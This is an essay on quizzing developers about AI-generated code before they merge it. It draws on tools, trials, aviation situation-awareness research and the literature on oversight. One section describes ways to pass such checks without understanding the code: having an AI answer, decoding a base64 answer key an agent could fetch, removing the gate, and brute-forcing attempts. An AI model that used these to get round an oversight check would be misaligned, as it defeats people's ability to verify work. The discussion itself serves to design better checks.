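The payment programmer could answer the first four questions correctly and still miss the last, because only the last requires knowing about the client's own attempts. Results for the same people also differed by kind of question in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where agent users did worse than chatbot users on recall and purpose but about equally well on the effect of a change.

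*Quizzing the Session* has the agent ask progressively harder questions about each item on the list. The user first explains the item in their own words, then answers a recall question, then one that applies the idea, and finally one about an unusual case or what would break if something changed. The item counts as understood only after the last question. This shows where the user's understanding stops, but it takes several questions per item. If there is time for only five questions in total, most should be about failures and unusual cases, because someone who can answer those usually knows the simpler facts too.

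Questions also differ in how much they depend on the particular piece of work. *grask* is a tool that sometimes prepares one multiple-choice question after a Claude Code session, for the developer to answer later. Its instructions require the question to teach something that applies elsewhere. One example asks why, in a retry loop that waits longer after each failure, adding a random delay matters more as the number of clients grows. Without the random delay, clients cut off by the same outage would all retry at the same moment and overload the service again.

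That is useful to anyone who writes retry code, but an experienced engineer could answer the question without having seen the program, so a right answer is weak evidence that they know what this program does. The number 9 in the payment example applies only to one shop's code, but the programmer needs to know it before merging.

### Having an AI write the questions

*(Im)Paired Programming* needed a different quiz for each of 54 students within a minute or two of the student finishing, so the researchers wrote templates and had an AI model, GPT-5.2, fill them in from each student's code.

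One template was a question about what would happen if an element on the page were renamed while the rest of the site stayed the same. In one student's game, the model found an element named "status" and generated a question about renaming it "game-status". The right answer was that the element would never update, because the code that updates it would still use the old name. Under its instructions, the model had to describe what the code did, even if the student had meant it to do something else, and drop the question if the student hadn't attempted that part of the game.

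Each template came with a sample answer, which the model sometimes had to replace. For a question about which elements a style rule affects, the sample answer was those whose ID, a unique label, matches the one in the rule. But some students had written the rule for the page's `body`, which the browser finds by element type. The sample answer was wrong for them, so the model made a different option the correct one.

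For the recall questions, the right answers came directly from the student's files, and the model invented only the wrong ones, such as plausible names for functions that didn't exist. A program could then confirm that the real names were in the code and the invented ones weren't. Between 99% and 100% of the questions about function names and style rules passed this test. A person had to check the questions about page elements, and 94% to 95% of a sample passed. The researchers also reviewed 40 of the purpose and change questions and found the marked answer correct in all of them.

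An accurate multiple-choice question can still reveal its answer, for instance if the right option is the longest. The instructions therefore limited differences in length to five words and banned phrases such as "no longer", which would hint that something changes. To test the wording, two students who hadn't seen the code answered 12 recall questions. They scored 0.38, against 0.5 for random guessing, so the wording evidently didn't help them much, though there were too few answers to rule out a slight clue.

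It also covered only recall. Readers learn from the question about "status" that the code finds the element by its name, so a web developer who had never seen the game could work out the answer. Another reason the two groups did equally well on questions about changes may be that they could answer some by reading carefully, whether or not they already understood their own code.

A quiz writer can repeat the outsider test by giving the quiz to a colleague who hasn't seen the work, or to an AI system without access to it. If either does much better than chance, the questions are measuring general skill or good guessing.

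Wrong options are most useful when each one matches a mistake someone might make. Berdy has his agent base them on how related parts of the same program behave. In his question about the merge freeze, one option was his own mistaken belief that either label was enough. For the payment question, an answer of 3 would mean the programmer forgot the client, 6 would mean they added the two limits instead of multiplying them, and 12 would mean they took the client's limit to be 3 retries after a first attempt.

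Listing those numbers also gives a hint, because a programmer who sees 9 among the options may start wondering what to multiply. Asking for the number without options avoids that. Lehtinen and colleagues point out that a computer can mark a single value about as easily as a multiple-choice answer. Explanations in the programmer's own words reveal more, but a person or an AI has to judge them.

Better models presumably write better questions. When dkamm launched PR Quiz in 2025, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cost more but wrote better questions in limited testing. However, no model can write questions about a file it hasn't read.

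### Where the right answers come from

The easiest way to get an answer key is to have an AI write it along with the questions. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a tool that does this, the Commit Comprehension Gate. When a developer opens a pull request, the tool sends the diff to Claude, which writes three multiple-choice questions and their answers. The tool posts the questions as a comment and blocks the merge until the developer gets all three right. It hides the key in the same comment, encoded in a way that anyone could decode. Marking only involves comparing letters, so it is instant and needs no further AI calls.

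An AI that did the work can repeat its own misunderstandings in the answer key. Suppose the agent that wrote the payment wrapper never opened the client's file. If it then writes the quiz, it will wrongly put the maximum number of requests per click at 3. The programmer also answers 3, passes, and comes away more confident than before.

Using a different AI for the quiz might not help, because any model that reads only the diff lacks the same fact and will probably reach the same answer. The answer key needs to draw on evidence that the agent and the programmer didn't already share.

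The best such evidence is usually what happens when the system runs. For the payment question, a programmer or an agent can write a fake payment service that accepts requests, never answers, and counts them:

```
service = FakePaymentService(answers=False)
shop = Shop(payment_address=service.address)
shop.click_pay(card, amount=20)
print(service.requests_received)      # prints 9
```

The fake has to replace the outside service and leave the shop's real client in the program. If it replaced the client, it would count 3. With a small change, the fake can also be used to answer the second payment question. It accepts each payment, drops the reply, and counts the separate charges it would have made. An agent may well write this code, and may get it wrong, but a few lines that count requests are much easier to check than a statement about a whole program.

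The same approach works for the sales forecast, where someone can change the cancellation rate in a copy of the forecast. For a written report, the answer key should come from the sources it cites. Some questions about code also can't be answered by running it, such as why the agent chose one design over another. For those, the best evidence is whatever the agent recorded when it made the choice.

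Researchers in programming education have built answer keys without an AI model. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) describes questions whose answers come from a program's structure or from its state while it runs. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) does something similar for Scratch, a programming language for beginners, using software that analyses the code without running it. It also notes that students who answer such questions correctly tend to do better and are less likely to drop out. Answers computed this way are dependable, but the software can only generate the kinds of question its makers built into it.

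Berdy's daily quiz at Mergify combines the two approaches. An AI writes each question, but the answer has to come from an assertion in the company's tests, and the explanation gives the file and line. The answer to the freeze question comes from a test asserting that a pull request with only the "hotfix" label stays blocked. Berdy built the quiz this way because he thinks a false answer key is worse than no quiz, since it teaches people something wrong with confidence. If he disagrees with an answer, he can open the test and check it.

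The quiz still has weak points. The tests establish the right answer but don't show that the other three options are false, and Berdy has caught a couple of supposedly wrong options that were also correct. The quiz also can't cover untested behaviour. Finally, a test shows what the program does only under the test's own conditions, which may be artificial. For example, a quiz built on tests that use a stand-in for the payment client would mark 3 as correct.

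*grask* looks for faulty answer keys by having the AI judge, in a separate step, whether each option is true, without seeing the key, the explanation or the record of the session. The tool keeps a question only if the AI judges exactly one option true and that option matches the key. This removed 6% of 47 stored questions, including one whose key described a conflict between two names that doesn't happen. The method suits *grask* because its questions are about general principles. It couldn't catch a key that gave the wrong number of payment requests, because the AI would need to see the program to judge that.

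### Freezing the cockpit

The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* answered with their code out of sight, apart from the snippets in the questions. Aviation researchers have tested people this way since the late 1980s. Endsley's *Direct Measurement of Situation Awareness in Simulations of Dynamic Systems* describes SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), a method for measuring how well pilots understand what is going on around them.

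While a pilot flies a mission in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens, and asks what the pilot has noticed, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter can then compare the answers with the true values recorded by the simulator. An answer counts as right if it is close enough to be useful, for example within 10 miles per hour of the aircraft's actual speed. A question about December's sales could also allow a margin of error.

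Some of Endsley's rules also apply to a quiz on AI-generated work. She encourages pilots to guess when they aren't sure, because they would also have to rely on assumptions in a real flight. A programmer who isn't sure how many requests a click sends should likewise give a number, since that is the belief they would act on. Endsley also wants each set of questions drawn at random from a list that covers the whole task. Pilots who know the topics in advance pay more attention to them and less to everything else, so their scores rise without their overall awareness improving. If a team's quizzes always asked about retries, its programmers would probably start reading the retry code closely and skimming the rest.

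The main criticism of SAGAT is that stopping the simulation may change what the technique is supposed to measure. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a reference page on aviation safety, quotes the researchers Sarter and Woods, who wrote in 1995 that halting the simulation is likely to disturb "the very phenomena the investigator wishes to observe". Endsley tested this with six former fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no stop, in a third they had been told to expect a possible stop but none came, and in a third the simulation did stop. The number of enemy aircraft they shot down and the number of times they were shot down didn't differ significantly between the three conditions. With six pilots, though, the test could have missed a modest effect.

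Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, compared 14 reviews of such methods and found that they disagree about whether SAGAT is disruptive. One review found no harm to performance or workload in any of 11 studies that looked for it, while others concluded that the freezes interfere.

This criticism matters less for finished code, which stays the same while someone answers questions about it. A more relevant objection is that programmers can normally open the client's file whenever they like, so a quiz with the code closed might fail someone who would have looked up the answer before doing anything risky.

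Moens and colleagues report on a rival to SAGAT called SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method), which keeps the displays on and lets people look for the answer. SPAM detected an expected difference in awareness in 64% of studies. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended. These figures come from different studies, so they aren't a direct comparison, but they fit the idea that letting people look things up hides some of the gaps in their awareness.

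A quiz on code can get both kinds of information by asking each question twice. The programmer first answers with the code closed, which shows what they believed when they were ready to merge. They then open the code and may change their answer, which shows whether they can find the right one. The payment programmer might well answer 3 both times if they don't think to look in the client's file.

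In most of the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, pilots' and other operators' ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with how well they answered factual questions. The ratings may reflect how confident or busy people felt.

### When an answer doesn't match the key

When an answer doesn't match the key, the person, the work or the key may be wrong. For example, if an AI wrote a key that gives 3 as the answer to the payment question, a programmer who has read the client's file and correctly answers 9 will be marked wrong.

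The quickest way to tell these apart is to run the case again. If the result contradicts the key, the question needs correcting. If it agrees with the key, somebody has to reread the request, and sometimes ask the person who made it, to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable. A score of 4 out of 5 leaves all of this out. A more useful record includes the question, the person's answer, what the system did, and what came of it, whether a bug report, a better question, or only that the programmer now knows about the client.

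In *grask*, the `/wrong` command rejects a question based on a misreading of the session. The Commit Comprehension Gate doesn't seem to offer any way to dispute the answer key. The author can retry without limit, but the questions stay the same until the code changes. If the key is wrong, someone who understands the code can pass only by choosing an answer they know is false or by changing the code to get new questions.

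Some of the person's mistakes also matter more than others. Collier and Folleso, who adapted Endsley's method for the control rooms of nuclear power plants, asked operators whether quantities such as the water level in part of the reactor system were rising, falling or staying the same. They counted the changes that operators missed separately from those they reported when nothing significant had changed. A quiz on code could make the same distinction. A programmer who wrongly thinks that a customer might pay three times may waste an afternoon adding protection that already exists. Wrongly thinking that the code prevents this is worse, because the programmer will then let customers pay three times.

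### How much a perfect score proves

Shihipar and Litt both merge or share code only after a perfect score, and Litt's quiz has five questions. How much a perfect score proves depends on how the questions were chosen and how reliable the answer key is.

Blind guessing is the smallest worry. With four options per question, someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all five right. If clumsy wording lets them rule out two options each time, the chance rises to 1 in 32. Guessing matters more for middling scores. Berdy's first result, three out of ten on four-option questions, is no better than chance, since someone guessing at random would get three or more right almost half the time.

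Partial understanding is much harder to detect. A programmer who is wrong about 20% of a program's behaviours has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of correctly answering all five questions about behaviours picked at random. It takes 14 questions to bring that chance below 5%. Berdy says one of his questions takes about two minutes, so 14 would take nearly half an hour, which is a lot for a change of eight lines.

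Longer quizzes are also more likely to have an error in the answer key. If 5% of keyed answers are wrong, which is close to what *grask* and *(Im)Paired Programming* found for some of their questions, then 23% of five-question quizzes have at least one error in the key.

| Number of questions | Chance that someone wrong about 20% of behaviours gets a perfect score, if the key is right | Chance that the key has at least one wrong answer, if 5% are wrong |
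|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 14 | 4% | 51% |

With 14 questions, a strict perfect-score rule would stop about half of the people who understood everything. They would then have to work out which answers the key lists as correct, which is a different skill from understanding the code. A perfect-score rule is therefore reasonable only if people can challenge the key and settle the dispute by running the case. The rule then effectively requires them to explain every mismatch before going ahead, and a disputed answer doesn't count against them if it turns out to be right.

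Repeated attempts, however, make the check easier to pass. PR Quiz allows three by default. If each attempt had five new random questions, and the programmer who was wrong about 20% of behaviours learned nothing in between, their chance of passing would rise from 33% on one attempt to 70% over three. They would normally learn from their mistakes, but mostly about the behaviours already tested.

These figures all assume random questions, which are an inefficient way to find a particular danger. If a program has 50 behaviours worth asking about and one of them could charge customers three times, five random questions will include it only 10% of the time. Asking about the five most harmful behaviours instead will include it every time. A perfect score then shows that the person answered correctly about the behaviours that could do the most damage, but it isn't reliable evidence about the other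 45.

The air traffic research on the aviation safety page supports choosing this way. Controllers in one experiment remembered twice as much about the aircraft they were actively directing as about the others, and some researchers argue that remembering a lot about the others could be a bad sign. A test that gives every aircraft equal weight would penalise controllers for paying attention to the right ones. Similarly, a programmer who knows the payment code well and has forgotten how the footer works is probably better prepared than one who half remembers both.

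Berdy's quiz gives each area of the product a weight that rises when he does badly in it or hasn't seen it for a while. An area that he always gets right and saw today has a weight of 0.1. An area where he gets three questions in ten right and that he hasn't seen for a month has a weight of 1.6, so it is 16 times as likely to come up. This is a good way to learn a large program over several months, but the weights don't account for harm, and Berdy complains that rare cases come up as often as common ones.

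For a single change, the programmer can choose some questions by risk and the rest at random. Endsley recommends a similar mix for experiments that need certain questions every time, adding random questions about the rest of the task so that people can't prepare for the fixed ones alone. In a five-question quiz on the payment change, three questions could always be about what happens to the customer's money when something fails, and the other two could be about anything the click sets off.

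## Do these checks work, and how are they passed without understanding?

A comprehension check could stop someone from merging work they have misunderstood, and it could leave them better able to repair or change that work later. The closest experiment so far tested only the second benefit. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, Sankaranarayanan (2026) had 78 beginners build a small web application. A third of them had to explain AI-written code before they could add it to their program.

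### The Explanation Gate trial

The participants were US undergraduates in computing and related subjects, or recent coding bootcamp graduates. They knew basic JavaScript but had never worked professionally with React, the toolkit they had to use. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 26 people to each of three groups. One group wrote the code by hand, with access to the official documentation. Another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely. The third had the same AI with a tool called the Explanation Gate switched on.

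Everyone had up to 90 minutes to build a program that lets students sign up for courses and warns them if two classes overlap. When someone in the third group tried to apply code from Claude, a window blocked the change and prompted them to explain the code's causal logic and how it handled state updates. State is the information a program keeps track of while it runs, such as the list of courses a student has joined. A second AI model, GPT-4o, scored each explanation from 1 to 5.

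| Score | What the explanation does | Example, in simpler words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restates the code, goes in circles or is irrelevant | Clicking the button adds the course to the list |
| 2 | Names one relevant feature without connecting it to others | A function sends the course's ID to the database, then the screen changes |
| 3 | Explains how parts affect each other | The code waits for the database to confirm before updating the list, so the two stay in step |
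| 4 | Begins to cover unusual cases or limits | An error handler keeps old data off the screen if the request fails, but a timeout might be different |
| 5 | Covers unusual cases and the wider design | The list updates immediately, and the code undoes the update if the request fails |

The pass mark was 3. After a lower score, the window stayed locked and the judge asked two or three guiding questions. The 26 people reached the gate 172 times and made 412 attempts, an average of 2.4 each time.

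Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and put the same fault into each program. The code no longer waited for the database to confirm a new course, and no longer removed the course from the screen if the request failed. On a slow connection, a course could appear on a student's list and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand.

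| | By hand | AI without the gate | AI with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build the program | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Average score on automated tests of the program | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Building took about a third longer with the gate, and the finished programs were about as good. Ten more people could then repair the fault with the gate than without it. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

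The comparison with people who worked by hand is harder to interpret. Most of them used nearly all of their 90 minutes without finishing their programs, so the AI saved more time than the table shows. They also had less code to search when the fault appeared, which may have made the fault easier to find.

### Understanding, or one answer?

The gate's question was how the code handled state updates, which is also where the fault was planted. Sankaranarayanan later removed two steps from the code, waiting for the database and undoing a failed update. The sample answer that earns a 3 describes the first step, and the one that earns a 5 describes the second. The samples were there to calibrate the judge, but the judge's guiding questions could lead people to the same points. In one published example, the judge's feedback to a student is that their explanation doesn't connect the request to the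 server with the state update.

Among the people in the gated group who repaired the fault, 64% said they knew where to look only because of the gate. They may have understood the program well or remembered which part came up repeatedly in the gate's questions. A fault in the code that compares class times would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The overlap limits the result, but the trial still supports using a check to help people remember the most harmful behaviours, which is what a team wants when it asks about them. The trial is much weaker evidence that a few explanations give people a general understanding of a program.

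Extra time with the code may also account for some of the benefit. People in the gated group spent an average of 36.3 minutes writing, reading or explaining code, compared with 18.5 for those who used AI freely. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay itself might have helped. The study could have tested this with a fourth group that reread the code for the same length of time without explaining it.

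The participants were beginners, and Sankaranarayanan suggests that the gate might only burden experts. The repair came straight after the building, so the trial doesn't show what participants would have remembered a month later. They also had to do the repair without AI, whereas a programmer in late 2026 would normally have an agent to help.

The trial also doesn't cover the payment programmer's situation. Sankaranarayanan added the fault after people had explained and applied the code, so the trial didn't test whether explaining the code would have helped them notice a mistake that was already there.

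Passing the gate didn't guarantee that people could repair the program, since 10 of the 26 who used the gate failed to do so. Sankaranarayanan says one of them gave circular explanations. But eight of the people who wrote their code by hand also failed, though they presumably understood much of it. Finding a fault takes debugging skill as well as knowledge of the program.

No comparable trial of quizzes with working professionals seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Oertel and colleagues included professional developers in their fault-finding experiment but didn't test a quiz. So the evidence about professionals comes mostly from people such as Litt, Shihipar and Berdy describing their own habits.

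### Making people think before they accept advice

There is more research on a broader category called cognitive forcing functions, which are software designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In a well-known experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

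Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds. These last three designs give people a chance to form their own view before they read the AI's, though none of them is a quiz.

| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Saw the advice immediately | Had to click, choose first or wait | Had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
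| Picked the same wrong ingredient as the AI | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The forcing designs made up for a little less than half of the harm done by bad advice. People would still have done much better on these meals with no advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, Buçinca and colleagues found that people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). Rejecting good advice apparently offset some of the gain from rejecting bad advice.

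Later experiments found a similar trade-off. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photos showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In three experiments with 80, 77 and 86 people, delaying some of the AI's input or making it optional didn't significantly change overall accuracy. When people had to request the AI's answer, they did so for only about a quarter of the pairs and made more mistakes on pairs where the AI would have been right.

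In the third experiment, people in one condition decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, so anyone who made the same mistake as the AI got no warning. Similarly, a quiz won't alert a programmer to a mistake that is also in its answer key.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested checks that were closer to a quiz. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and planted an error in three of the plans. After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed at some step of the plan. Another group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

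People asked about the AI's assumptions accepted fewer of the faulty drafts than people asked what-if questions about what might change, but neither group differed significantly from people asked no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions were the most effective, but they base this on comparing the two kinds of question. When they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group asked about assumptions had lower odds of judging the work accurately than the group asked no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

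None of these questions had a right answer, so people who had misread a plan could answer and carry on without learning of their mistake. Marking the answers may be the most helpful part of a comprehension check, though no experiment seems to have tested a check without marking.

Other results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which showing only part of an explanation made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions. Doctors have instead tried training people to recognise situations where their first impression could mislead them. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, this training improved mental health professionals' diagnoses of written cases in one randomised trial but didn't reduce medical students' errors in another study.

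*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in the meal research, people already inclined to reason things through gained the most from being forced to think. If the same is true of code, a gate would help careful readers more than the people who merge without reading, who need it most.

### Tests in classrooms and clinics

Teachers and doctors have long used questions to improve understanding. Psychologists use the term "retrieval practice" for recalling something in order to learn it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled more of the passage after five minutes (81% compared with 75%) but less after a week (42% compared with 56%).

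A quiz might therefore do little for someone's knowledge of a change on the day they merge it, but more when they return to it later. The comparison is imperfect because a passage stays the same, while other people keep changing a program. A programmer who remembers the number 9 a month later will be wrong if a colleague has since lowered the client's limit.

A doctor or nurse using the "teach-back" method asks patients to explain in their own words what they need to do, such as when to take a drug. If the answer is wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. The Explanation Gate borrows the term, but clinicians treat a wrong answer as a fault in the explanation rather than in the patient, so patients have little reason to hide their confusion.

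Clinicians don't always check patients' understanding, even though it takes only a moment. In a 2003 study, Dean Schillinger and colleagues analyzed recorded appointments with diabetes patients who had difficulty with health information. The doctors checked patients' recall or understanding of only 12% of the new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check were more likely to have well-controlled blood sugar, but those doctors may also have been better in other ways.

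Medical researchers face a problem even closer to the programmer's, because people often sign a consent form for a study without understanding it. In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed ways to improve participants' understanding. In all five trials that quizzed participants about the study and corrected their mistakes, scores rose significantly. But Flory and Emanuel warned that participants might have memorised the answers without understanding the study any better. The Explanation Gate trial has much the same weakness, because its questions and final test covered the same few lines of code.

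### Ways to pass without understanding

When dkamm announced PR Quiz, one forum reader joked that the next week's announcement would be a tool that answers the quizzes. Others asked how to automate the answers or said they would have to build an agent to do it. That would be easy, because an AI can usually answer questions that another AI wrote from the same diff.

The Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the account that opened the pull request. This stops a colleague from answering, but not an author who copies the questions into a chatbot. The students in the Explanation Gate trial could have done something similar, since they had Claude open next to the code. Sankaranarayanan describes no safeguard against pasting in an AI's explanation, and the software recorded only the length of each explanation, so nobody can check the wording afterwards. Having people answer out loud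 to a colleague is the best remedy, but it takes up two people's time.

Some tools make cheating easier than necessary. The Commit Comprehension Gate hides its answer key in the quiz comment because IslandBytes wanted the tool to work without a database. The tool encodes the key in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. IslandBytes' example begins `eyJxdWVzdGlvbnMiOiBb`, which any free decoder turns into `{"questions": [`. An agent that downloads the comment's full text would also get the key, even if the author never asked for it.

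This is easy to fix. The tool already needs one password-like secret, stored in the project's settings, to call Claude. With a second secret, it could encrypt the answer key and still not need a database. The fix requires one more setting and some work to keep the secret away from code that outsiders submit.

An author could also submit a pull request that removes the quiz, as another reader of dkamm's announcement suggested. Someone replied that a rule could require human review for any change to the files that run the quiz. Such a rule adds little work because those files rarely change.

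Repeated attempts are harder to deal with, because people need a second chance to learn from a mistake. The Commit Comprehension Gate never limits attempts, so a script could try every combination of answers to its three questions. If each question has four options, there are only 64 combinations. An author can also make a trivial edit to get new questions, which may be easier. dkamm's PR Quiz limits attempts, but a project can switch the limit off.

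A better remedy is to change the case after each wrong answer. Suppose the payment programmer answers 3 and learns that the correct answer is 9. The next question could be how many requests one click would send if the wrapper made 2 attempts and the client made up to 4. The correct answer is now 8, so someone who memorised 9 without understanding how the layers combine will get it wrong. However, somebody has to prepare and run the second case, and every new question brings another chance of an error in the answer key.

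People can also pass by repeating what they have just read. Shihipar's agent puts the quiz at the bottom of a report on the change, so an answer may be a few paragraphs above the question. The remedy is to include at least one case that the report doesn't work through. That makes the quiz less pleasant, and whoever writes it has to run the case to find the answer.

Trivial questions let people pass even more easily, and a predictable question can become trivial with use. The Explanation Gate asked about state updates every time. After a few rounds, someone could learn that the judge accepts answers saying the code waits for the server before updating the screen, and give that answer whether or not it's true of the new code. In the trial, 62% of the rejected explanations only repeated the prompt or the names in the code, so the judge stopped many of the emptiest answers. But Sankaranarayanan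 doesn't report checking how often it passed explanations that sounded right but were false. A person could find out by reading a sample of the answers and checking them against the code.

People get tired of quizzes. At the company that doubled its output, developers averaged 44 pull requests a month by April 2026. If each pull request came with five two-minute questions, a developer would spend more than seven hours a month answering them, not counting reviews of other people's work. People who see the same warning every day learn to dismiss it without reading, and they could easily come to treat a daily quiz the same way. A team can limit quizzes to risky changes, but then someone has to decide which changes are risky and will sometimes be wrong.

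### Choosing to take a quiz, or having to

Someone who takes a quiz voluntarily has no reason to cheat. Litt and Shihipar could merge their code without taking one, so having an AI answer for them would only waste their time. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) reports a similar habit in the diaries of 207 students working on team projects. One student described rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it.

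Most people probably won't make this effort unless something prompts them. In a survey of 116 people who code with AI, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that only 25% thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Of all respondents, 99.1% had at least once accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported such bugs more often.

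The Explanation Gate trial also shows how uneven voluntary effort can be. Of the 26 people who used AI freely, the six who later repaired the fault had asked Claude an average of 4.2 questions about its code, such as why it had used a particular function. The 20 who failed had asked an average of 0.4. Asking questions may have helped the six, or they may have been better programmers from the start. Most of the group hardly asked any questions, while the gate required people in the other group to explain their code whether or not they were curious.

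Making the checks compulsory creates its own problems. In the trial, 72% of the gated group at first called the gate annoying or an obstacle. At work, a manager might also use the results. One reader of dkamm's announcement would consider firing developers who often failed, and another replied that those developers would just get an AI to answer. dkamm said that companies would love to track reviewers' scores. If people can lose their jobs over a low score, they have good reason to look up the answers to hard questions instead of working them out.

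A team could instead require people to answer but not to pass. The programmer would have to predict a number, see what the code does, and then decide whether to merge. Nobody else would see the score. This removes most of the reason to cheat and still shows programmers when they have misunderstood the code. It can't stop someone who types "3" without thinking and ignores the result, so a team might still want to require a correct answer for changes that could lose customers' money. No experiment seems to have compared these arrangements.

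### Asking in person

A colleague who asks questions face to face can follow up on an answer, which a form can't do. If the payment programmer says that the code "handles retries", the colleague can ask what happens when the service never replies, and then where the client sets its own limit. The programmer also has little time to consult an AI between questions.

Universities have returned to oral questions because written work no longer shows what a student knows. At New York University's business school, Panos Ipeirotis and a fellow teacher became suspicious of unusually polished assignments in 2025 and began asking students to explain them in class. Many couldn't justify basic choices in the work they had handed in, even when it was well structured and thoughtful.

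Questioning every student themselves would have taken the teachers too long, so they had an AI voice agent conduct the final oral exam. It questioned 36 students for about 25 minutes each, which would have taken a human examiner 15 hours. The total cost was about $15. In a survey afterwards, 70% of the students who responded agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but 83% found it more stressful than a written one. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether expecting an oral exam made students understand their work better. Replacing the human examiner also makes cheating easier again, because a student at home can have a second AI listen and suggest answers.

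A software team can question developers about only a sample of their pull requests. If a colleague spends five minutes asking about one pull request in ten, a developer with 44 a month would have about four such conversations, taking about 40 minutes a month of the two people's combined time. If the team picks the pull requests at random after the written quiz, developers can't know in advance which answers they will have to defend, so copying answers from an AI becomes riskier.

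Some people understand code but explain it badly under pressure, and a junior developer may find a senior developer's questions intimidating. Letting them open the code and run it as they answer would help with both problems. It would also help when the colleague asking the questions has the same misunderstanding, because running the code on the case in question would show that both are wrong.

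## Should people have to understand what they deploy?

A team that makes comprehension checks compulsory assumes that people should understand AI-generated work before they use it. That isn't obvious, since people use many things they don't understand, and most can drive a car without knowing how its gearbox works. People give several arguments for requiring understanding, and these arguments support different kinds of understanding.

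### Knowing when to step in

An operator who doesn't know what a system normally does can't easily tell when it is going wrong. Suppose a payment service stops responding, and a graph shows nine times as many requests as orders. A programmer who knows that the code has two nested retry loops, each making up to three attempts, can lower one of the limits. A programmer who expects only three requests per click may assume that customers are each clicking three times and spend an hour trying to find out why.

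*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists what a person needs to reduce an AI system's risks by overseeing it: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation to choose an action that helps, enough self-control to carry it out, and the intention to do the job properly. The paper calls the knowledge condition "epistemic access".

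A comprehension check tests only whether someone understands the work. A programmer who passes still can't fix a problem if only another team can change the live system, and may be too tired to fix it after 20 hours awake. They may also not want to fix it if delaying the release would cost them a bonus.

Overseers don't need complete knowledge, either. Sterz and colleagues accept that overseers may be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. How much is enough depends on the situation. A worker beside a factory robot needs to see when it is about to hit someone and know where the stop button is, but doesn't need to know how the robot plans its movements.

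An alarm can replace some of this knowledge. A monitoring program could alert an engineer whenever requests exceed four per click, and the engineer could undo the latest change without knowing what it did. But somebody has to set that limit, which requires a belief about how many requests are normal. Undoing the latest change helps only if that change caused the problem, and the team may have merged the wrapper months before the outage. This is a good argument for knowing how a system behaves when something fails and how to make it safe, but a weak one for knowing how the code is written.

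### Responsibility and blame

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue from responsibility in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals mainly with weapons and self-driving cars. They propose two conditions for human control. The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a soldier's reasons for sparing civilians. The "tracing" condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

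Philosophers often explain tracing with a drunk driver. The driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but people trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a programmer who didn't know about the 9 requests may still be responsible for them, because they could have found the problem by looking at the client's file. Sterz and colleagues count people as morally responsible only if they know enough about their situation. Taken literally, that would excuse anyone who chose not to look, but under tracing they can still be responsible because they made that choice.

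The tracing condition requires only one such person, so the shop's cashiers don't have to understand the payment code if a programmer does. In the payment example, though, the client's author knew about its 3 attempts and the programmer knew about the wrapper's 3, but nobody knew that the combination could make 9 attempts. The agent combined them, and an agent can't be held responsible for the result.

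*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* describes this as a break between knowledge and responsibility, which used to go together because whoever owned a design also answered for its failures. In its survey, 93.1% of developers agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

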